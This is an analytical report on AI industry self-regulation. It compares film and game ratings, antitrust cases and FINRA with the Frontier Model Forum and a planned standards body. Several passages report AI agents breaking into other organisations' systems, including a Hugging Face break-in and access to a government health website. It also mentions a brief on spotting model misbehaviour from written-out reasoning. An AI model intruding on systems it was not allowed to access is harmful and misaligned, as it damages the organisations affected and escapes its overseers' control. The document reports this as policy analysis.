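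Hollywood's first system of self-censorship worked because the big studios owned many of the best cinemas. From 1934 they agreed to show only films approved by their trade association's Production Code office. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, and they had to sell their cinemas. In 1953 *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy without the Code's approval, played in enough independent cinemas to become a hit. The Code formally remained in force until the 1960s, but producers could now make money from films that ignored it.

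The threat of regulation that led to the 1968 film ratings came from states and cities. In April 1968 the Supreme Court allowed states to keep sexual material from minors even if adults could lawfully buy it. On the same day it struck down a Dallas film-classification law as too vague, which suggested that a clearer law might survive. The Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade association, could expect dozens of local rating systems. It launched its own rating system that November with the cinema owners' national association.

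The association's raters gave each film a label, and cinemas decided whom to admit. An R rating meant that under-age viewers had to come with an adult, but no general law required cinemas to enforce this. Many cinemas, however, would not book an unrated film or one with the most restrictive rating, so a studio that wanted a wide release had a commercial reason to submit its film and sometimes to cut a scene.

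Video-game makers followed a similar path. In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Lieberman then introduced a bill to have a federal commission oversee ratings if the industry did not produce an adequate system itself. The industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994.

Console makers gave the ESRB more force than cinemas had given the film ratings. A publisher needs a licence from Nintendo or Sony to sell a game for their machines, and the console makers came to require an ESRB rating. They also refused games rated Adults Only, and most large shops would not stock those games or unrated ones.

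In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB only changed the game's rating, from Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only, but large chains then removed the game from their shelves. The publisher, Take-Two, put the cost of the resulting returns at roughly $25 million.

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The FTC then began sending 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games, tickets and music without a parent, to see whether shops and cinemas enforced the ratings. The table gives the percentage who succeeded.

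| Survey | Games rated Mature | Tickets to films rated R | Music with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 76% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

Game shops went from tied for the worst result to the best in about ten years. The ratings had existed since 1994, so they alone cannot explain the change. The FTC's repeated checks probably helped, as did big chains that programmed their tills to prompt for a customer's age. Music shops improved more slowly. The music industry's warning label did not specify an age, so cashiers had no clear rule to apply.

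In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that California's ban on selling violent games to minors violated the right to free speech. That made similar state bans very unlikely to survive, but the FTC's next survey found no increase in sales to minors, and the ESRB still operates. By then shops and console makers had their own reasons to keep the system, such as avoiding angry parents. The ratings therefore lasted, and they worked for the narrow task of getting shops to refuse sales. The surveys did not measure whether children played violent games at home.

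Obeying the ratings also cost shops and publishers little. A shop that turns away a 14-year-old loses one sale, and the publisher can still sell the same game to adults. An AI safety rule might delay a company's main product by months, so an outside enforcer would have to threaten a much greater loss to make the company comply.

### Who could do this for AI?

Anyone enforcing the Forum's guidance would need something simple to check. A cashier can read the rating on a box, but the Forum does not certify companies or grade models, and its jailbreak scale rates only individual attacks. If the Forum began to issue a yearly verdict on each developer's safety practices, several kinds of outsider could act on it.

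Cloud providers look most like console makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power that many developers need, and sell other companies' models to business customers. Any of them could refuse to offer a model without a good verdict. But Google, Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own, so a cloud provider's refusal would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic. The providers also compete with some developers and have invested in others, which gives them reasons to be too strict or too lenient.

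Insurers are a less promising source of pressure on AI companies than INPO's record suggests. A nuclear insurer did make its policies depend on INPO's evaluations, but Thomas points out that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million of cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion for a single airliner. The government provides further cover above that amount because private insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. An AI company might also give less weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it, since it could never pay the full damages.

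Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. After decades of failure, insurers got companies to adopt basic precautions, such as installing security updates promptly. Thomas notes that they did this by insisting on well-known practices rather than by judging difficult technical questions. An AI insurer could require members to follow the simpler parts of the Forum's advice, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a new model was safe to release.

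Large customers could write safety terms into their contracts, as foreign buyers did with management standards in Christmann and Taylor's study of firms in China. A bank or hospital has a strong interest in whether a model leaks data or makes mistakes. It has less reason to pay extra to prevent the model from helping a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Government departments are better placed to demand such terms, since they buy AI on a large scale and are supposed to care about public safety.

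Governments can also turn voluntary practice into law. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The Forum's reports are an obvious place to look for that consensus, so a developer that ignored them might have to explain why to the state, even though the Forum doesn't require an explanation.

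SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause without breaking that rule. To prevent this, a legislature would have to write a minimum standard into law or give an agency the power to set one, as the nuclear regulator does for reactors.

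### What antitrust law forbids

Under American antitrust law, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint refusal to deal, in which competitors agree not to do business with someone, may fall into either category.

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned makers of expensive women's clothes who wanted to stop cheaper manufacturers from copying their designs. Copyright law did not protect the designs. Guild members refused to supply any shop that sold copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores, audited its members, held hearings and imposed fines.

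The Guild thus had nearly every power that the Forum lacks, and the Supreme Court counted this against it. The justices called it an "extra-governmental agency" that had taken over the work of legislatures and courts. They upheld the FTC's order against the Guild's boycott and said the boycott would have been illegal even if copying were wrong. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny computing power to developers that had no safety framework, they would risk a similar ruling.

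*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows how a statute can help an industry body defend its enforcement actions against antitrust claims. Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange, relied on private telephone lines to its members. In 1959 the exchange ordered the members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why or give him a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that federal law required the exchange to police its members, and that this duty could justify conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Silver won because the duty did not justify cutting off a competitor without a chance to reply. The Forum has no comparable legal duty, so it would have to defend any punishment under ordinary antitrust rules.

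The Court was more lenient toward private associations in a 1985 case about a stationery buyers' cooperative. It held that expelling a member is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something companies need in order to compete. By that test the Forum could probably expel a member today, since a company can sell AI models without belonging to it. If cloud providers and customers began to demand membership, the Forum would have more power over its members, but expelling one would be legally riskier.

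*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the writing of safety standards. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

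A jury awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The steel companies argued that they had been trying to influence government, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the companies had rigged a vote in a private association. But it also recognised that private safety standards can help competition when experts set them on the merits and fair procedures stop interested companies from controlling the result. The Forum therefore has a legal reason, as well as ethical ones, to put outsiders on its board before it writes a standard that could keep a competitor out of the market.

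An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A court could reject the same argument from AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous.

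Much safety cooperation is still lawful. Companies can fund joint research, lobby governments together and publish voluntary standards based on technical merit. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of information about computer threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That statement should cover much of the Forum's warning channel, provided members do not use the channel to discuss prices or product plans. A cloud provider can also decide on its own to drop a careless customer, just as a cinema can decide on its own which films to show.

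The antitrust risk increases when competitors agree on release dates or on how much computing power to use. An agreement to delay the next generation of models limits output, whatever its motive. Companies planning such an agreement can ask the Department of Justice whether it intends to sue, but a favourable answer would not prevent a lawsuit from a private company harmed by the agreement.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

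Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had started the discussion with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to AI companies, that frontier developers coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones.

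Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for the developers' part of this plan. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports Ferguson's warning that this could look like "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, maintained that developers did not need a waiver to cooperate on safety.

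Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. A new competitor would threaten the same companies that would write the standards, and the steel-pipe makers showed how easily a safety argument can serve a commercial purpose. Thomas, writing five months earlier about a different proposal, thought the danger was less serious in AI than among small brokers. He argued that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so complying with safety rules would add little to the barrier to entry. That is true of the largest developers, but a small company's cheap model could still lose its market if the standard required expensive tests.

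Whether OpenAI was right depends on what the companies want to agree on. They can compare safety tests, exchange warnings and recommend a common standard under existing law. The legality of a binding promise to hold back new models until all of them meet the standard is much more doubtful, though such a promise would best answer Anthropic's complaint that it could not pause alone. Amodei's request looks unnecessary if developers only want to test one another's models, but they would be unwise to agree to a slowdown without a waiver or a statute.

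Congress could limit a waiver to specific safety measures, give it an expiry date and require the companies to publish their agreement. An agency could review it and hear objections from smaller developers. These conditions would answer part of Ferguson's objection, though the agency would need enough expertise to recognise a rule that only protected the companies that wrote it.

Fladgate reports that during the dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercially available models, with a guarantee that neither would keep the other's data. Such a contract would give each company a legal claim if the other broke the terms, which is more than the Forum's published rules give any member. But it would cover only models that customers can already use, so neither company could use it to stop the other from releasing a dangerous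 one.

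## Has the Forum weakened when the threat of regulation eased?

The Frontier Model Forum cannot compel its members to do anything, so their effort might last only as long as they worry about government regulation. Most of the American online privacy bodies closed or shrank in 2001 and 2002, as a federal law became less likely. The threat of regulation eased similarly for the Forum's members in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety.

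The Forum did not weaken in 2025. It published more papers than in the year before, and its members signed their agreement to share warnings. But the year is a weaker test than it looks, because Europe and some American states were tightening their rules at the time and the members had probably already committed to paying.

### How the threat rose and fell

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. That December, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The same month, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Google, Meta and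 OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic decided after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The threat of American regulation began to recede on 29 September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Trump won the presidential election that November after promising to repeal Biden's order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025. In February Vice President Vance warned an international AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. Some members of Congress then tried to block state AI laws for up to ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against this.

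In Europe, by contrast, regulation tightened. From 2 August 2025, the AI Act required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, although the European Commission could not fine them for another year.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. That same month, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Whether these laws apply depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European threshold at 10²⁵ calculations and the Californian and New York thresholds at 10²⁶.

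Washington changed course in 2026. By early June Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for government testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to his administration, thought the order was a step towards licensing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make frontier developers hire government-licensed auditors to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. It would also block, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, so some companies might have welcomed it. Transformer doubted that it would pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical. Illinois had passed a bill requiring audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

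That summer, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, which added to the pressure. The FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. On 10 November Australia's government announced that it would legislate compulsory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including independent evaluation, published safety frameworks and rapid reporting of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government had not yet published a draft law or a starting date. It also had its own complaint against OpenAI, whose agent had got into a government health website and whose disclosure it thought inadequate.

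### What the Forum did in each period

The table counts the 23 issue briefs and technical reports on the Frontier Model Forum's own list, as it stood on 10 September 2026.

| Period | Threat of new rules | Briefs and reports | Other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 – September 2024 | Rising in the United States and Europe | 4 in 14 months | Amazon and Meta joined. The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants. Revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024. |
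| October 2024 – September 2025 | Falling in Washington, rising in Europe | 12 in 12 months | Members signed the information-sharing agreement. The Forum took over the Fund. Revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025. |
| October 2025 – May 2026 | Low in Washington, rising in the states | 4 in 8 months | The Forum awarded a second round of grants and published an update on nuclear security. |
| June – December 2026 | Rising in Washington, the states and Australia | 3 by 10 September | The executive director testified to Congress. In November the Forum published its jailbreak scale. |

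The Forum's output tripled as the threat of regulation from Washington fell, but this does not show that the weaker threat made it more productive. The executive director had no staff until March 2024, so the Forum could hardly have published much in its first year.

The result changes little if the period of low threat began with Trump's revocation of the order rather than Newsom's veto. On that dating, the Forum published eight papers in the 18 months before the threat fell and eight in the six and a half months after. But after 4 August 2025 it published no brief or report until 27 January 2026, its longest gap since its first winter.

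A count of papers is a poor measure of effort, because a short brief counts as much as a technical report that took months. It also leaves out private work, including everything members have told one another under the 2025 agreement. A paper also adds to the count whether or not anyone follows its advice. The Forum published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That was too little time for a brief to change how OpenAI ran its tests, so the break-in does not prove the advice useless.

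### Why 2025 did not look like 2001

If the members had been working mainly to satisfy Washington, they should have lost interest in 2025. The Forum would have published less, the sharing agreement would have stalled, and at least one company would probably have looked for a way to leave. The work should have picked up again in 2026, once the White House returned to the subject.

The agreement is the best evidence against this hypothesis. The members' lawyers had started work on it about a year earlier, when the threat was still high, but signing it in March 2025 was a new decision. By then Biden's order was no longer in force, and the companies could have let the talks lapse without much political damage. The Forum says they have since used the agreement.

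The rise in revenue is much weaker evidence, although it looks impressive next to the privacy bodies' decline. It probably came from the fees of Amazon and Meta, which had joined before the threat eased, and fiscal 2025 seems to have started six months before Trump took office. The members' three-year commitments would also have kept them paying even if they had all lost interest.

European and state rules are a good alternative explanation for the busy year. If those rules kept members working, the Forum should have concentrated on subjects the new laws covered, and to a large extent it did. It published four of its technical reports on safety frameworks between April and August 2025. At the time, the European Commission was finishing a code of practice on the same subjects, which developers could follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The last of the four reports appeared two days after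 the European duties began.

Other organisations' work on safety frameworks supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 METR (2025) updated a template that developers can adapt for their own frameworks, taking most of the content from the European code and some from SB 53 and a survey of existing company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the campaign group grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI does not belong to the Forum, so something other than membership must have prompted it, most obviously the deadlines.

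Still, European pressure cannot explain everything. The Forum lists five formal comments to governments, all to American federal bodies, including two in 2025. It lists none to the European Commission or to California. The members also did not take a common position on the European code. Five signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The members may have preferred to deal with the EU separately, in which case European pressure would have affected the companies more than the Forum.

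Some of the Forum's activity in early 2025 also resulted from promises its members made under pressure in 2024, before the threat of regulation eased. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and all six Forum members (Amazon and Meta had joined the day before), promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Forum then published a brief on the components of a framework in November and another on thresholds on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened. It also held an event there on bringing the companies' approaches closer together, according to its annual report.

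Members might also have carried on with the work simply because it requires little of them. If so, papers and meetings would continue, but members would avoid anything burdensome, such as inspections. This fits the record well.

The Forum published nothing between August 2025 and January 2026, possibly because a small staff had taken over the AI Safety Fund that summer and had to choose the next grants by November. A delayed loss of interest might also explain the gap, but the Forum resumed publishing in January, the month SB 53 took effect and about four months before Trump's new order, so it was not waiting for the federal government to act.

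On balance, the record is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the Forum depends on the White House. It is much weaker evidence on whether the Forum depends on governments in general, because the US federal government, the states and Europe have not all lost interest at the same time since 2023.

### The signs of fading, one by one

The NAI and the other privacy bodies showed five signs of decline, and most of them are absent at the Forum or hard to apply to it:

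- No member has announced that it is leaving, though Meta's position is unclear, and nobody has joined since May 2024. The Forum has not created a looser grade of membership either. Its first tax return, on Siviq, describes a single class of voting members. But the three-year commitments probably kept all six in place until July 2026, when the pressure was high again, so the companies have never had to decide whether to stay while the threat was low.
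- The Forum's guidance has kept up with the technology better than the NAI's rules did. In 2026 it issued briefs on agents, on copying a competitor's model, and on whether developers can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- It has not stopped any audits of its members, because it never promised any. The nearest equivalent is the advisory board of outsiders that it promised in 2023 and that has never visibly appeared.
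- The Forum has never published figures on warnings or breaches, so it cannot be accused of publishing fewer, but outsiders could not see a decline in the warnings either. It said a little more about the sharing agreement in 2026 than it had in 2025.
- Reported income has grown, but the latest figure seems to end in June 2025, only five months after Trump took office. The Forum filed its first return almost eight months after the end of the financial year. At that pace, the accounts for the first full year after the revocation will appear in early 2027.

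### Survival, growth and harder duties

The Forum has survived. In November 2026, more than three years after its launch, executives from all four founding companies and Amazon publicly endorsed its new jailbreak scale.

The Forum's only known growth in membership and revenue came early, when Amazon and Meta joined. It has published at a steady rate, with seven briefs and reports in 2024, eight in 2025 and seven in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its subjects have widened to include nuclear security.

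The members show little sign of having accepted stricter duties. Sharing under the 2025 agreement is voluntary. A March 2025 brief proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts and for the developer alone, but presented this as preliminary thinking. Of the Forum's 18 issue briefs, eight have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Caution was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had much experience of testing these models. By 2026 governments were writing firm requirements on the same subjects, which makes it harder to argue that the science was still too undeveloped for any commitment.

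The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* reported in February 2026 that every member has a safety framework and that each framework treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. This is the best case for progress, since none of the six companies had published a framework in July 2023. The Seoul promises and the new laws also required frameworks, so the Forum deserves only part of the credit. The Future of Life Institute also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

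### Where members went in 2026

The pressure of 2026 gave the Forum more work, but when the companies wanted to make new commitments, they mostly made them somewhere else.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to check them, accept an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The Forum could have made any of these a condition of membership. Two of the signatories are outside the Forum, and Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

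The accord may change little. AI Central points out that the document is 308 words long, names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties, and argues that the signatories were already doing what it asks. It also suggests that they are writing the rules Congress will later adopt, because the accord says its measures may one day make sense as law. Zvi, in *AI #188*, sees more value in the accord because it gave the companies a go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards.

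OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been able to meet through the Forum for three years, and helping to develop standards is one of its mandates. Yet two weeks before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a separate standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

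The three companies seem to think the Forum is unsuited to setting binding standards, though they may not think it does its present work badly. Six companies with one seat each would have to agree before the Forum could police any of them, so three willing companies may find it quicker to start a new body. The three supported the jailbreak scale two months after their plan became public, so they had not abandoned the Forum's technical work.

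A new body could still weaken the Forum without any member resigning. Both would need advice from the same security and biology specialists at the same companies, who also have other jobs. Members could keep paying their fees to the Forum for years while their best staff attended the new body's meetings instead.

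## Would the standards body now planned by three members be stronger?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modeled their planned body on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which can expel a firm from the trade. The Forum has no comparable power. But FINRA gets its power from a statute, and the three companies now intend to go ahead without the government. Based on what is public so far, the new body would expect more of its members than the Forum does, but it isn't clear how it would make them comply.

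### The plan from July to December

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the idea on X in July 2026. By then he had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He wanted a body, backed by Washington and funded by AI companies, that would test the most advanced models for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

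At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Hassabis expected companies to want the tests, because being tested would show that they were important. Within a day, the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI had called it "a good starting point for discussions".

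Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began holding working-group meetings that month, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report. Sam Altman said that he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading companies had to set up a standards body even if the government did not support one. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together.

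The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September The Information reported that they were going ahead alone. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's name is tentative and that the working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive. According to later press reports, the body's standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

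Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the companies have published no charter. An online aggregator has since reported a formal launch, but no known company statement or report from a major news organisation confirms it. As of December 2026, the Authority is therefore best treated as a plan.

### How FINRA got its power

Congress laid the legal basis for FINRA in the Maloney Act of 1938. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American financial markets, was only four years old and could not easily watch the thousands of small dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The act let dealers form an association to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The following year they registered FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part in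 self-regulation to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

Firms did not have to join at first, but the act allowed NASD members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that stayed out therefore had to trade at public prices and could hardly take part in selling new shares. Without the act, this arrangement would have looked much like the dressmakers' boycott that the Supreme Court condemned in 1941. In 1983 Congress required nearly every broker that dealt with the public to join.

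The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed brokers. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individuals, and takes in more than $1 billion a year. Its examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. It imposed nearly $90 million in fines in 2023 and about $60 million in 2024. In a typical year it bars roughly 200 people and expels a handful of firms. In its largest case, in 2021, it made the trading app Robinhood pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over misleading information and outages.

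FINRA's fines work because a broker cannot trade without belonging to it. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue to collect a $1 million fine from the firm Fiero Brothers. Anyone who has left the business for good can therefore ignore a fine, but a broker who wants to keep working has to pay.

The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. It has also had to discipline the brokers' association, the NASD. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the NASD's stock market, almost never quoted certain prices, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers who had too much influence over it, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. An industry can therefore capture even a body backed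 by statute, but here the SEC had the power to intervene.

Critics of today's FINRA disagree about whether it is too soft or too powerful. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them, though the employers who hired them share the blame. Other critics object that a private company should not be able to end someone's career. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

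An AI body could copy much of this by contract. Its members could agree to pay fixed fees, admit examiners and give outsiders most of the board seats, much as nuclear operators let INPO into their plants without any law requiring it. But they could not by themselves make a rival join, keep an expelled company out of the market or appoint a government agency to hear appeals, and they would have no statute to help them answer an antitrust claim. Without a statute and a supervising agency, the Authority would not be a self-regulatory organization in the legal sense, even if its rulebook closely resembled FINRA's.

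Hassabis's idea of starting with volunteers has a respectable precedent, since the brokers' association ran for 44 years before Congress made membership compulsory. But the AI companies would be starting without the kind of statute the brokers had from the beginning, and hoping that one came later.

### How does the plan score?

The table applies the five-point yardstick to Hassabis's proposal and to the companies' plan as the press described it in late September. The scores are for the later version.

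| Feature | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary at first, then every frontier model has to pass to enter the US market. | Three companies are involved. Nobody has said who else may or must join. | Weak so far |
| Funding | Substantial, and mostly from industry. | They have published no budget or rule for setting fees. | Undecided |
| Independence | Independent experts hold most of the board seats. | They have considered candidates for chief executive but announced no board. | Undecided |
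| Information sharing | The body tests models itself, so it sees the results directly. | It would set standards for reporting incidents. Nobody has said who would receive the reports. | Undecided |
| Enforcement | A model that fails eventually cannot enter the US market. | They have set out no powers. | Undecided, and probably weak without government |

Funding could cause more trouble than the table suggests. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis wrote that the money would have to be "substantial" to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing. If three companies split the cost equally, each would supply a third of the income, twice what any one member appears to supply at the Forum. FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms, so it can lose one without much damage. An AI body could protect itself by collecting several years' fees in advance or building a reserve before it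 had to judge anyone.

The body's strength would also depend heavily on who runs the tests. Hassabis wanted it to run its own, which would require computing power, specialists and access to unreleased models. A body that only set standards and certified auditors would be much cheaper, but it would depend on auditors presumably hired by the companies. The chemical makers did something similar in 2005, and two studies found no measurable improvement in their emissions or accidents. AI auditors could do better if they had to try to break a model's safeguards instead of checking that the company had a procedure for testing them.

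The government already does some of this testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can evaluate models before and after their release. An industry body could add more by publishing what a company must achieve to pass than by repeating those tests.

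Thirty days is a short time for testing, since Anthropic has found that laboratory trials can take longer than the gap between models. A review shortly before release would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The planned standards for reporting incidents could help with such cases, provided companies also had to report near misses.

### What would happen to a model that failed?

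If the Authority opens in early 2027 and one of its founders' models fails a test that spring, the company might be free to release the model the same day under the plan reported in September. The final stage of Hassabis's proposal would instead bar the company from deploying it in the United States until it passed.

The Authority could still publish the result, which is more than the Forum does. A pass or fail would give outside enforcers the simple verdict they now lack, and the publicity might hurt a company trying to sell to banks and hospitals. But if the company could veto publication, or resign before the result came out, it might lose very little.

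The founders could instead sign a contract that required each of them to hold back a failing model or pay a large sum. That clause would make the Authority stronger than the Forum, but agreements of this kind are the most likely to attract an antitrust suit, so it would also be the hardest clause for the Authority to adopt without help from Congress.

### Amodei's alternative

In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something stronger, a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. By the last stage of Hassabis's plan, American law would also keep a failing model off the market, so in July the two men differed mainly over who should judge the models. The difference grew when the White House order stalled, because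 the body now proposed has no legal power to block anything.

An agency could bind xAI and any newcomer without their consent, and no company could threaten to withdraw its funding. But aviation gives reasons for caution. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, the FAA grounded the rest only after regulators abroad had done so. An AI agency would probably depend even more on companies' staff, because few people outside the companies know how to test these models.

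A second worry is that a government could block a model for political reasons. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The objection has some merit, but it also applies to Hassabis's original plan. TechCentral reported that critics feared a body backed by Washington would give the government an easier way to switch models off.

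The FINRA arrangement partly answers both worries, since a private body does the technical work and a government commission can overrule it. That depends on the commission having some independence and enough expertise to notice when the private body is wrong. Although Anthropic is involved in the new body, Amodei may still want an agency and regard the Authority as the best available option while Congress does nothing.

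### Would it shut out open models?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who writes them.

Developers that publish their models' weights have particular reason to worry, because they cannot withdraw a model after release as OpenAI could with ChatGPT. If a test required a model's safeguards to withstand a determined user with a copy of the weights, nearly every open model would fail, and the companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competition. The exemption for start-ups would not help a developer once its models reached the frontier.

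But developers can't recall an open model after release, as they can a closed one. That is a good reason to be stricter with open models that can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A fair test would measure how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, taking into account how users can modify it after release. Many capable open models would pass, because similar help is already available. A rule that simply required developers to keep control of their weights would deserve Gomez's description.

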